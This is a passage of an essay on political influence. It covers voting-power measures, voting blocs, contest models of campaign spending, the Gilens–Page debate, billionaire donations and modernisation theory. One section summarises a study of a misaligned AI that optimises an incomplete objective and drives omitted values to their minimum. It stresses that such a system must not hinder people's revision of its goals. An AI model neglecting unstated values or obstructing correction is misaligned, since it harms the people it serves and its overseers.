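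Penrose's measure can also be turned into a share by dividing each voter's chance of deciding by the sum of everyone's chances. This share is called the Banzhaf index, after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who independently reinvented Penrose's approach in 1965. A voter's share of influence can fall while her absolute influence, which Penrose's measure gives, rises. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) gives an example with four people. At first only three of them have a vote, and a proposal needs three yes votes. Each voter has a 1/4 chance of deciding and a third of the influence. Then the fourth person gets a vote too, and a proposal still needs three yes votes. Each of the original voters now decides whenever exactly two of the other three vote yes, which has a chance of 3/8. Their shares have dropped from a third to a quarter, but each voter's absolute influence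 has risen by half.

When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, all ten existing members became less likely to decide a vote in the council. Ireland's chance fell less than most of the others', so its share of influence rose.

Influence of this kind is clearly not zero-sum, but it may still matter what sort of influence people gain. Coleman separated the power to stop a proposal from the power to get one through. Under unanimity, each of the three committee members can stop any proposal that would otherwise pass. Under majority rule, she can do so only half the time, but her chance of being able to rescue a failing proposal rises from 1/7 to 1/2. Someone who mostly fears bad laws could reasonably prefer unanimity, even though majority rule doubles her score on Penrose's measure. Majority rule also raises the chance that a proposal passes from 1/8 to 1/2. Coleman called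 this chance the power of a collectivity to act, and it is a numerical measure of something close to what Parsons had in mind.

### Ten times as many citizens

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that citizens have less liberty as a state's population grows. In a state of 10,000 citizens, each has a ten-thousandth of the sovereign authority. If the number rises to 100,000, the laws bind each citizen as completely as before, but his share in making them is ten times smaller.

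Penrose's measure falls more slowly. If *n* people vote by coin toss, each has a chance of about √(2/(π*n*)) of deciding the outcome. That is about 0.008 for 10,000 voters and 0.0025 for 100,000, a drop by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The typical gap between yes and no votes grows only with the square root of the number of voters, so the chance that the others tie exactly, leaving one voter to decide, falls at the same slow rate.

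The sum of everybody's chances of deciding a vote more than triples, from about 80 to about 252. Felsenthal and Machover warn against treating such sums like sums of money. In the council of 1958, the separate chances of France, Germany and Belgium added up to 0.8125, but if the three had always voted together, their joint chance would have been 0.75. Still, it follows from Penrose's formula that the sum is the average number by which the winners of a vote outnumber the losers. With 10,000 people voting by coin toss, about 5,040 get their way in an average vote and 4,960 do not.

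### A bloc of 200 votes

Suppose the firm, which had no votes in the town, acquires 200 and always casts them together. The other 10,000 voters still decide independently. There are now 10,200 votes, so a proposal needs more than 5,100 to pass. The independent voters cast 5,000 yes votes on average, with a standard deviation of 50.

The firm decides the outcome whenever between 4,900 and 5,100 independents vote yes. That range extends two standard deviations either side of the average, so this happens about 95 percent of the time. By Penrose's formula, the firm is on the winning side in nearly 98 percent of votes, against the 50 percent it could expect from luck. An independent voter decides the outcome only if the other independents almost exactly offset the firm's 200 votes. This is about 0.135 times as likely as an even split among them, so her chance of deciding the outcome falls from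 0.008 to about 0.0011.

| | Without the bloc | With the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one independent voter decides | 0.0080 | 0.0011 |
| Sum for the 10,000 independent voters | 80 | 11 |
| Chance that the bloc decides | none | 0.95 |
| Sum for everyone | 80 | 12 |

The independent voters together lose about 69 points and the firm gains less than one, so influence is not conserved. The firm has only 2 percent of the votes, but it disagrees with the majority of the 10,000 other voters half the time, and nearly always wins when it does. In about 48 percent of decisions, the outcome is therefore the opposite of what most of them wanted.

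The change is much smaller for a single resident. She had very little influence over the outcome to begin with, and she would never notice her chance of getting her way fall from about 50.4 percent to about 50.05 percent. The town has mainly lost the assurance that the majority of its residents will prevail.

Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that voters have a reason to form blocs among themselves, even though this lowers the average chance of casting the deciding vote. When nine people vote by simple majority, each has a 0.273 chance of deciding the outcome. If three of them agree to vote together for whatever most of the three prefer, their chances rise to 0.391 each, and those of the other six fall to 0.156. The other six can respond by forming two blocs of their own, which leaves everyone with a 0.250 chance, lower than at the start.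 Gelman concludes that voting power is not a constant-sum quantity. The average is highest under majority rule without blocs, and a group that improves its own position can leave the others worse off.

The same applies in the town. If the 200 votes belonged to a residents' association that settled its position by an internal vote, each member would have about a 0.054 chance of deciding the outcome, nearly seven times her chance if she voted alone. The other 10,000 voters would lose as much influence as they did to the firm.

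The independent voters would regain some influence if a second bloc of 200 appeared. Suppose the firm and the association each have 200 votes and agree half the time. When they disagree, their votes cancel out and the independent voters decide as if neither bloc existed. The firm's chance of deciding falls from 0.95 to 0.5, while each independent voter's chance rises from 0.0011 to about 0.004. The sum of everyone's chances rises from 12 to about 41, and the independent voters' combined gain is far larger than the firm's loss.

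### Voters who do not toss coins

All of these figures depend on the assumption that people vote randomly. As Napel (2017) explains in *Voting Power*, this excludes any shared bias and any dependence of one voter's choice on another's. Felsenthal and Machover use the assumption to isolate the power that a voting rule itself gives each person, not to describe how people vote, so they deliberately ignore everything else about the voters. They compare equal power in this sense to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful in court. The measure is useful for designing a fair rule, but we may learn little from it about who has influence in an actual election.

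Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, used election results to test the assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. If they did, percentage margins would be far smaller in large electorates than in small ones. The researchers compared margins in US presidential elections by state from 1960 to 2000, and in elections to Congress, state legislatures and European national offices, and found that margins hardly shrank as electorates grew. They attribute this to events such as a recession, a scandal or a change in the public mood, which move many voters in the same direction. A voter's chance of deciding an election is therefore almost inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root as the assumption implies.

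These results support Rousseau's view much better than the random-voting model does. Given the slight narrowing of margins that Gelman and colleagues found, a tenfold increase in citizens would cut each one's chance of deciding an election to about an eighth. The sum of everyone's chances would rise by only about a quarter, whereas under random voting it would more than triple. With respect to the size of the electorate, a roughly fixed total therefore describes real elections well.

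In one theoretical case, total influence is also exactly fixed. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2009), in *A Stochastic Synopsis of Binary Voting Rules*, note that the Shapley–Shubik approach entails correlated voting, whereas Penrose's treats all patterns of votes as equally likely. If all voters have the same unknown probability of voting yes, with any value from zero to one equally likely, the chance that a given voter decides the outcome equals her Shapley–Shubik index. Among *n* voters with one vote each, that chance is 1/*n*, exactly Rousseau's fraction, and the chances sum to 1 under every voting rule. Felsenthal and Machover object that such voters behave like clones. Real voters presumably fall somewhere between this case and Penrose's, and the more independently they make up their minds, the more the total can grow.

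The bloc has much less effect if voters swing together. Gelman and colleagues imagine an election with 10,000 voters in which forecasters expect one party to get 52 percent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, each voter has about a 0.0011 chance of deciding the outcome without a bloc. (The article gives a figure of about 0.00018, which does not follow from these numbers.) If the firm adds its 200 votes, it decides the outcome about 21 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when the other voters toss coins. Each independent voter's chance falls by only about 3 percent. The sum of everyone's chances falls from about 10.6 to 10.5, so the independent voters still lose slightly more than the firm gains. The sum fell much further in the coin-tossing example, from 80 to 12, because coin-tossers almost tie, which lets even a small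 bloc decide most outcomes.

For a single election under a fixed rule, the premise that one party's gain in influence must be another's loss may be close to the truth, though arithmetic does not guarantee it. Everyone's influence can still grow when a committee drops an unnecessary veto, a deadlock ends, or a town gains control over a disease. Higher income does not bring about any of these changes by itself, although it may pay for sewers that help control disease.

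Measuring influence by the chance of deciding a vote also leaves out what happens before the vote. A resident who persuades 500 neighbours has far more influence than her one ballot gives her, and money can pay for persuasion on a larger scale. In the 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz drew attention to a less visible form of power, the power to keep an issue from being decided at all. If the firm can persuade the council's chair never to schedule a vote on protecting the meadow, the residents' votes cannot protect it, however many they have.

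## How resources become influence, and what growth does to the shares

Economists use *contest models* to describe the effect of money spent before a vote. These formulas convert what each rival spends into its chance of winning or its share of a prize. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one in 1980 to study how interests compete for government favours. With a contest model, one can calculate how growth changes the shares.

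### Tullock's formula

If two sides spend *x* and *y*, the first side's share is *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ). Each additional rival adds its own spending, raised to the power *m*, to the denominator.

The exponent *m* sets how sharply the result depends on the ratio of spending. At *m* = 0, money makes no difference. At *m* = 1, a side's share of influence equals its share of the spending. When *m* is very large, the side that spends even slightly more nearly always wins. In the example of Ann and Ben's cake, where votes take the place of money, picking one vote at random corresponds to *m* = 1, and majority rule corresponds to an infinitely large *m*.

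As with the town's shares of wealth, multiplying everybody's spending by the same factor leaves the shares of influence unchanged, because the factor cancels. But it raises the price of influence. Suppose one side spends 60 and the other 40, with *m* = 1. If the first side spends 1 more, its share rises by about 0.4 percentage points. After tenfold growth, the same extra 1 buys only about 0.04 points. Everyone has ten times as much money, but influence costs ten times as much, so growth gives the town's residents no more influence, just as it doesn't help the bidder who ranks 101st for a hundred Picassos.

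Now suppose that growth is unequal. Citizens' resources double from 60 to 120, while AI owners' resources grow ninefold, from 40 to 360. That would take 25 years at annual growth rates of about 2.8 percent for citizens and about 9.2 percent for the owners.

| Exponent | Citizens' share before | Citizens' share after |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 55% | 37% |
| *m* = 1 | 60% | 25% |
| *m* = 2 | 69% | 10% |

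In every row, citizens become twice as rich but go from having the larger share of influence to the smaller one. A high exponent raises their share at first, when they have more to spend than the other side, and lowers it later, when they have less. A low exponent makes the fall in their share smaller but does not prevent it.

The shares in this formula sum to one by construction, as Shapley–Shubik indices do. The formula therefore assumes a fixed total to divide and can't be evidence that one exists. It also gives each side's chance of getting its way, which is not quite the same as how much that side changes the outcome.

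Tullock's formula still has theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical foundations of contest models into four types, and find that all four can lead to the family of formulas that includes Tullock's. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived this family from axioms. The main one is, roughly, that a third rival's spending does not affect how two others fare against each other. Tullock's version requires a further axiom, that scaling everyone's spending by the same factor leaves their chances unchanged. Anyone who uses the formula therefore assumes that equal growth is neutral, so the formula can't be used as evidence for it.

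### When equal growth changes the shares

Skaperdas also derived a formula in which each side's chance of winning depends on the *difference* in spending. Suppose the richer side spends 60 and the poorer side 40, and this lead of 20 gives the richer side a 60 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 2. Suppose also that every further 20 multiplies those odds by 1.5. If both sides double their spending, the lead grows to 40 and the richer side's chance rises to 69 percent. If both spend ten times the original amounts, the lead is 200 and the chance is 98 percent. Equal tenfold growth therefore cuts the poorer side's chance from 40 percent to 2 percent. This formula seems less suited to campaigns than Tullock's, since people are more likely to miss an extra leaflet in a full letterbox than in an empty one.

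Under Tullock's formula, a side that spends nothing gets nothing, however little its rival spends. But real citizens have votes and free hours even when they have no money, so suppose that each side also has a fixed endowment of 100 that growth cannot increase. The poorer side adds 10 in money and the richer side 90. With *m* = 1, the poorer side's share is 110 out of 300, or 37 percent. After both sides' money grows tenfold, it is 200 out of 1,200, or 17 percent. The share falls because growth has made the equally divided part of their resources matter less, even though both sides keep their votes and hours and the ratio of their wealth is unchanged. Fixed endowments therefore break Skaperdas's scaling axiom, which requires that multiplying both sides' money by ten leave their chances unchanged.

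The poorer side would lose less if growth also made an hour of its time more effective, for example through schooling. It would also lose less if money could not replace votes. A firm can pay canvassers to replace volunteers, but it can't legally buy votes.

Growth can also help the poorer side. Suppose each side needs 10 to live on and can put only the rest into politics. With incomes of 12 and 90, they have 2 and 80 left for politics, so the poorer side's share of the total is 2.4 percent. If both incomes double to 24 and 180, they have 14 and 170 left, and its share rises to 7.6 percent. Growth can also give people time to go to meetings if they no longer need all their time to get food. The poorer side gains less if living costs rise with incomes, as rents often do.

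In both examples, growth moves the poorer side's share of influence towards its share of total wealth, which is 10 percent in the first and about 12 percent in the second. The share of influence falls in the first example because votes and hours had kept it above that level, and rises in the second because poverty had kept it below. So the effect of evenly shared growth depends on whether influence was more or less equal than wealth to begin with. A rich democracy where almost everyone can afford some political activity looks more like the first example.

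This assumes that each side spends whatever it can, and most people don't. Suppose that winning the vote on the riverside depot is worth $30 million to the firm and $10 million to the residents, and that each side spends until another dollar no longer pays for itself. With *m* = 1, the firm spends about $5.6 million and the residents $1.9 million, which gives the residents a 25 percent chance. That equals their share of the combined $40 million at stake, and neither side's wealth affects it as long as both can raise these sums. If the residents could raise only $1 million, the firm would do best to spend about $4.5 million, and the residents' chance would be 18 percent. Growth that let them raise the full $1.9 million would bring their chance back to 25 percent, but further growth would not increase it.

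That supports Freiman's point that people do not buy more power just because they can afford it. But stakes tend to grow with wealth. An owner with nine times as much capital has nine times as much to lose from a 1 percent tax on it, and so has reason to spend more fighting the tax. The residents, unlike the firm, also have to get many people to contribute. Their $10 million might belong to ten thousand people with $1,000 each, and each would prefer the neighbours to pay for the campaign. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large, scattered groups often fail to organise for this reason.

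### An optimiser that leaves influence out

In a contest, citizens lose influence because somebody is trying to beat them. They could also lose it to decision-makers whose goals don't include citizens' influence. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of neglect. A person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and relies on a robot to improve them, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

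One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A system that gave all four equal weight could reach 5 on each, for a total of 20. But well-being is hard to measure, so the designers program the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.

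The system reduces diversity only because, as long as any is left, giving some up allows a little more revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which the result is worse than any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

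They keep the constraint fixed throughout, but economic growth would loosen it. If the limit rose from 100 to 400, a system that counted all four attributes could reach 10 on each, for a total of 40. The neglectful system would reach about 14 on each of its two, for a total of 28. That is more than the best total possible before growth, so growth would more than make up for the neglect. It would also leave room to restore diversity if somebody asked for it. For example, a country that let its air get dirty while it built factories can later afford filters and keep the factories.

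Shares of influence always sum to one, no matter how much the economy grows. In the *m* = 1 example, raising citizens' share from 25 percent back to 60 percent therefore means lowering the AI owners' share by 35 percentage points, however rich both groups have become.

In the model, someone maximising output reduces citizens' influence only if that influence lowers output. Public hearings delay the depot, which gives a council that cares only about output a reason to cut them, but it also has a reason to keep them if they catch expensive mistakes in the plans. A share can't fall below zero, so the model's worst results apply only if having no influence at all would be catastrophic, which depends on what those who hold the influence do with it.

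Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two main remedies. The robot could hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard without a full list of them, or the person could regularly revise the robot's objective. They prove that revision can produce steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too fast for the person to react. They add that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to revise its objective. For citizens, that ability is their political influence. Citizens who have lost clean air can still vote for filters, but once they lose their say over government, they can't use it to get it back. This seems a better reason to single out influence than the arithmetic of shares.

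### Whose preferences policy follows

The most famous evidence that policy responds more to people with more money comes from the United States. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Gilens and Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a proposed policy change. For each change, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

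Support from average citizens, affluent people and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two groups held neutral, a policy change had an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45 percent chance when four in five did. The chance stayed at about 30 percent however many average citizens favoured it.

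Their results for interest groups fit the contest model quite well. Business groups together had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part on each issue. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group.

Gilens and Page also warned that policy making is not necessarily zero-sum. Average and affluent Americans often want the same things, so average citizens often get their way without having caused the outcome. Similarly, Luxembourg was on the winning side half the time in the council of 1958, even though it had no power.

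Critics have since used the same data to argue that the affluent do not dominate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 89.6 percent of the proposals. They disagreed on the other 185, and the rich got their way on 98 of those, or 53 percent. The difference from an even split was not statistically significant, and it amounts to one extra win every two years. The rich did somewhat better at getting changes passed, with the government adopting 37 percent of those that only the rich favoured and 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured. People at the 10th percentile did worse than either group, mostly because the middle and the rich blocked what they wanted.

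These win rates do not measure influence in the counterfactual sense, and part of the dispute is about whether that matters. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that coincidence is not enough, and claimed that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015) then pointed out in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this claim rests on 5.1 percent of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades would have been different. That may reassure someone who cares about getting good policies, but it is less reassuring to someone who worries about what happens when the affluent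 change their minds.

The newest criticism is more basic and concerns how Gilens tried to separate the groups' influence, which was to look only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that this step can hide the influence of the poor through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears when the sets are combined.

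Suppose, for example, that among proposals the affluent like more than the poor do, 40 percent pass when 30 percent of the poor support them, and half pass when 50 percent do. Among proposals the poor like more, 30 percent pass when 50 percent of the poor support them, and 40 percent pass when 70 percent do. In both groups, proposals with more support from the poor pass more often. But if the two groups are the same size and we pool them, 40 percent of proposals pass at every level of support, and the poor seem to have no effect.

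Enns tested this on artificial data in which the 10th and 90th percentiles had exactly equal influence. Gilens's method gave a coefficient of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens had found in the real data. After Enns corrected for the paradox, the real data gave 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. This doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence, because the corrected method also gave nearly equal coefficients on artificial data in which only one group mattered. The groups' opinions are too similar for these data to show whom politicians listen to. Enns thinks the 2014 model, which used all the proposals, is also inconclusive, because its results depend heavily on the estimated correlation between survey errors in the two groups' answers.

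Enns's correction also doesn't explain why, at a given level of support, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass. He finds no clear evidence that this pattern benefits the affluent, since it includes proposals that most of them opposed. He suggests that billionaires or the largest corporations might be causing it.

People at the 90th percentile aren't very rich. Enns puts their family income at about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page had argued that this group could stand in for the wealthy, because in a 2011 survey the views of the top 2 percent of earners were much closer to those of the top 10 percent than to the average person's. Enns disagrees and says the data can't show how much influence the superrich have. This limit matters here because the owners of AI in the contest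 example are much richer than people at the 90th percentile. The premise that influence follows resources has weaker support among ordinary and comfortable households than the fame of the 2014 article suggests, and these data hardly test it among the very rich.

It is also a claim about change over time, whereas most of these studies compare groups within one period. *Does Rising Income Inequality Threaten Democracy?*, a report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, contrasts goods with influence, as the argument examined here does, and treats the attention of political elites as the fixed quantity. It nevertheless finds no statistical evidence that the rich gained political power as their share of national earnings rose. If Enns is right about how little the data can show, that finding is weak evidence either way.

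### Who pays for American campaigns

Campaign money is much easier to count than influence, and a larger share of it now comes from very few people. The New York Times found that 300 billionaires and their close relatives gave 19 percent of all contributions in the 2024 federal elections, according to Political Wire's *Billionaires are swaying elections everywhere* (2026). Their share was 0.3 percent before 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision lifted many of the remaining restrictions. beSpacific's *How billionaires took over American politics* quotes a Washington Post analysis which found that federal giving by the 100 richest Americans had risen almost 140-fold since 2000, far faster than the cost of campaigns had risen.

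The 2026 midterms continued the trend. Welch (2026), in *Billionaires Buying Elections*, a report for a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, counted more than $1.7 billion from 170 billionaire families by late August, compared with $1 billion in the whole 2022 cycle. By early October, the 20 largest donors and donor groups had given $1.2 billion, about an eighth of everything raised (CNBC, cited in Political Wire, *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans*, 2026). Money for outside groups, which may accept donations of any size, is even more concentrated. The transparency group OpenSecrets found that 1 percent of donors gave 98 percent of it (cited in Cameron, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, 2026).

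Growth in wealth explains only part of this. Billionaires' share rose from 0.3 to 19 percent, which means their giving grew about 78-fold relative to everyone else's, and their wealth did not grow nearly that much. The Star Tribune's reprint of the Washington Post article lists several causes, including new fortunes in technology and finance, lower taxes and three court decisions that removed limits on donations. The link between wealth and political spending therefore depends on the rules, and changing them can shift shares faster than growth does.

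The mix of large donors has also changed. Brunet (2026), in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, compares the top 40 donors in midterm elections since *Citizens United* and finds that the cryptocurrency industry has risen while organised labour has disappeared from the list. Gilens and Page found that unions were among the few interest groups that tended to want the same policies as average citizens. If the contest model is roughly right, average citizens have therefore lost some influence, even if no citizen has given less.

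A share of the money is still not the same as a share of influence, because billionaires gave to both parties, and donations to opposite sides partly cancel, as the two blocs of 200 votes did. Also, not all of the other seven eighths of the money in 2026 was given to oppose the 20 largest donors.

### What an extra dollar buys

If spending has diminishing returns, the richer side's advantage in influence is smaller than its advantage in money. In Tullock's formula, with a rival's spending fixed, each extra dollar adds less influence than the one before whenever *m* is 1 or lower. At *m* = 2, returns increase until a side has a quarter of the influence and diminish after that. A side that is far behind would then gain almost no influence from its first dollars, which may be why some groups never start spending.

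Election results are a poor guide to the size of *m*. Lake (2026) reports in *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash* that the bigger spender wins up to 90 percent of the time, but strategists in both parties told her that this is more because likely winners attract money than because money helps candidates win. Donors like to back candidates who are going to win anyway, so the figure would be high even if spending had no effect. The 2026 midterms seem to be evidence against a large effect. Cameron reports that most of the billionaires' money went to Republican campaigns, and that Democrats won both the House and the Senate. But the Republicans might have lost by more without the money, and donors can get a hearing from politicians in either party.

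The evidence from lobbying is slightly better. Gilens and Page describe a study of 98 issues before Congress, in which Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found a modest tendency for outcomes to favour the side with more resources. That suggests a low exponent. Gilens and Page built diminishing returns into their own measure of interest groups, reasoning that an eleventh group on one side matters less than a second, but they did not test this assumption.

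A low exponent would not protect citizens from unequal growth. At *m* = 0.5, their share still fell from 55 to 37 percent. They would be safer if, beyond some point, more spending had almost no effect whatever the other side did. For example, a voter who has already seen an advertisement fifty times learns nothing from seeing it again.

Suppose that a side which spends *x* has an effect of *x* / (*x* + 50), which approaches but never reaches 1, and that its share is its effect divided by the sum of both sides' effects. If the sides spend 10 and 90, the poorer side's share is 21 percent. After tenfold growth on both sides, it is 41 percent, because the richer side started closer to the ceiling and had less room to gain. Even the unequal growth in the first example, where citizens go from 60 to 120 and the other side from 40 to 360, would lower citizens' share only from 55 to 45 percent. Under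 this assumption, growth would do for campaigns what Estlund hoped more input would do for debates.

This depends on the poorer side still being able to reach people. Rawls doubted that it could, because political space is limited. If the firm books every advertising slot in the week before the vote on the depot, the residents cannot buy one with their extra money, even though most of the firm's advertisements are wasted.

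## Why ordinary citizens gained power during past economic growth

In the contest model, citizens lose influence when other people's wealth grows faster than theirs. Nineteenth-century Britain looks like a counterexample. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) cites estimates that Britain's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871. Yet more men gained the vote over the same period. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000 in a population of about 24 million. A second reform in 1867 raised it from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and a third doubled it in 1884. Parliament also passed labour laws that favoured workers, and between 1906 and 1914 it introduced state pensions, minimum wages, and health and unemployment insurance.

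Much of western Europe followed a similar path. If growth cannot give ordinary people more political power, it is odd that they so often gained power while their economies grew.

### Who lost what workers gained

Someone who thinks total influence is fixed can reply that workers gained influence because others lost it. When the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million in 1867, the share of the votes held by each man who could already vote fell by 44 percent. Landowners lost more. After the 1832 reform, 123 constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters, and a rich patron could often decide the result because people voted in public. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and redrew the constituencies in 1885. In 1911, the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws.

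The total amount of political influence probably grew as well. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. In 1870, 40 percent of ten-year-olds were in school, and by 1900 nearly all were. Parliament was now deciding things that had previously been left to families, churches and chance. Wealth can expand what people control, as when a town that can afford sewers gains some control over cholera. A landowner in 1910 may therefore have had a much smaller share of a larger total. Nobody measured the shares or the total at the time, so this history does not settle whether the total was fixed.

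Whether further growth will help citizens depends on why the people who held influence gave it up. If rising incomes were enough to make them do so, further growth should help citizens again. If they gave it up because they feared or needed workers, it depends on whether workers remain a threat or remain useful as the economy grows, which AI may change.

### Wealth and schooling

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that the richer a country is, the better its chances of sustaining democracy. He compared averages for more and less democratic countries. In Europe, income per person was $695 in the more democratic group and $308 in the less democratic one. In Latin America, the figures were $171 and $119. The more democratic countries also had more schooling, more industry and larger cities. Lipset's view became known as modernisation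 theory.

Lipset thought wealth changed how every class behaved. Workers with a secure income and some education can wait for gradual reform, so extremists appeal to them less. A large middle class rewards moderate parties. People with money and free time join more associations, which teach them political skills and act as a check on the state. The rich have less reason to cling to office in a country so wealthy that some redistribution makes little difference to them.

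The last of these points is the hardest to reconcile with the argument about shares, because Lipset argues that rich people fight less hard once they are wealthy enough to tolerate losing. But in the contest model, larger fortunes also give their owners more to fight for, and Lipset's averages cannot show which effect is larger.

Lipset acknowledged that Germany was industrial, rich and well educated, and still fell to dictatorship. He concluded that education is nearly necessary for democracy in the modern world, but not sufficient.

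### Comparing countries with their own past

Rich countries might be democratic because wealth produces democracy, because democracy produces wealth, or because something in their history produced both. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but they wanted to know whether Colombia becomes more democratic when it gets richer.

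They used democracy scores from 0 to 1 for up to 150 countries between 1960 and 2000, and estimated the equation

*d*ₜ = *α* *d*ₜ₋₁ + *γ* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *δ* + *μ*ₜ + error

where *d* is a country's democracy score, *y* is the logarithm of its income per person, and each step in time is five years. The term *μ* captures worldwide trends. The term *δ* is a *fixed effect*, a separate constant for each country that absorbs everything about it that doesn't change, such as its geography or colonial history. The effect of income is *γ*.

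Without the fixed effects, *γ* was 0.072, so doubling a country's income was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in its democracy score five years later. Adding them reduced *γ* to 0.010, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second measure of democracy gave a slightly negative estimate.

This result does not rule out the original estimate of 0.072. The standard error on the 0.010 was 0.035, so the usual margin of two standard errors reaches 0.080. The evidence is stronger in a simpler version that leaves out past democracy, where the estimate fell from 0.233 to 0.054 and the margin reaches only 0.146. The researchers also found no link across 25 countries from 1875 to 2000, but with an even wider margin of error.

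The link between growth and democracy reappears over 500 years. Countries that have grown faster since 1500 have also become more democratic, though much of this pattern disappears once Acemoglu and colleagues account for religion, the date of independence and early limits on rulers. They infer that countries set off on different paths at a few critical moments. For example, colonisation produced a society of small farmers in the northeastern United States, which suited elections and new industries, but large estates run on forced labour in Peru and Bolivia, which did not. If they are right, prosperity and democracy often have a common cause, and growth with a different cause need not bring democracy.

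Several replies defend some version of Lipset's view. Gundlach and Paldam (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, a comment with the same main title, argue that the method was bound to produce insignificant results. Fixed effects do discard all lasting differences between countries, which are much of what modernisation theory set out to explain. Britain and Sweden were also already near the top of the scale in 1960, so later growth could barely raise their scores. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, instead started in the early nineteenth century, when hardly any country was democratic. He found that income made countries more likely to become and remain democracies, even with controls for country and period. That contradicts Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, who had found no effect of income on moves into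 or out of democracy.

The effect also seems to be slow and uneven. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* repeats the 2008 analysis without assuming that income has the same effect everywhere, and finds different effects in former colonies than in other countries. *Economic Development and Democracy*, a review of the dispute, finds a consistent link over 10 to 20 years but not always over shorter periods. It argues that this is because development makes a country ready for democracy, and a shock such as an economic crisis, a lost war or a new leader then triggers the transition. The political scientist Daniel Treisman adds that fast growth helps a ruler stay in office in the short run. Dictators who promote growth to stay in power may therefore be preparing their countries for democracy after they fall.

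This version of modernisation theory is probably the most defensible, and it gives growth a smaller role than Lipset did. Higher income helps citizens gain power, but over decades, and mostly when something else has already weakened the people in charge.

### Why an elite might hand over votes

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites facing unrest gave poor people the vote because the poor had no reason to believe a promise of money in later years. If such promises were believable, an elite would seem better off handing out money and keeping the vote to itself, since it can expect poor voters to tax it.

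Suppose a country has 80 poor people who earn 10 a year each and 20 rich people who earn 60. The government can tax all incomes at up to 50 percent and share the proceeds equally. At any higher rate, people would switch to work the government can't tax. A revolution always succeeds if the poor attempt it at the right moment, but it destroys half the economy and leaves the rich with nothing.

| | Each poor person's income | Each rich person's income |
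|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without transfers | 10 | 60 |
| Elite rule in a year of maximum transfers | 15 | 40 |
| Democracy | 15 | 40 |
| After a revolution | 12.5 | 0 |

In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt. Suppose a chance comes in one year out of twenty, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war. A revolution would then give each poor person 12.5 a year for good, instead of the usual 10. The elite can offer 15 this year, but the poor can foresee that it will have no reason to go on paying once the danger has passed. If they value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's, getting 15 in years when they could revolt and 10 in the others is worth about as much as a steady 10.7. That is less than they would get from a revolution, so they would refuse the money and revolt.

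If the elite gives the poor the vote instead, their majority lets them set the tax every year, even after the threat of revolution has passed. They can expect 15 a year, which is better for them than a revolution, and the rich keep 40 instead of losing everything.

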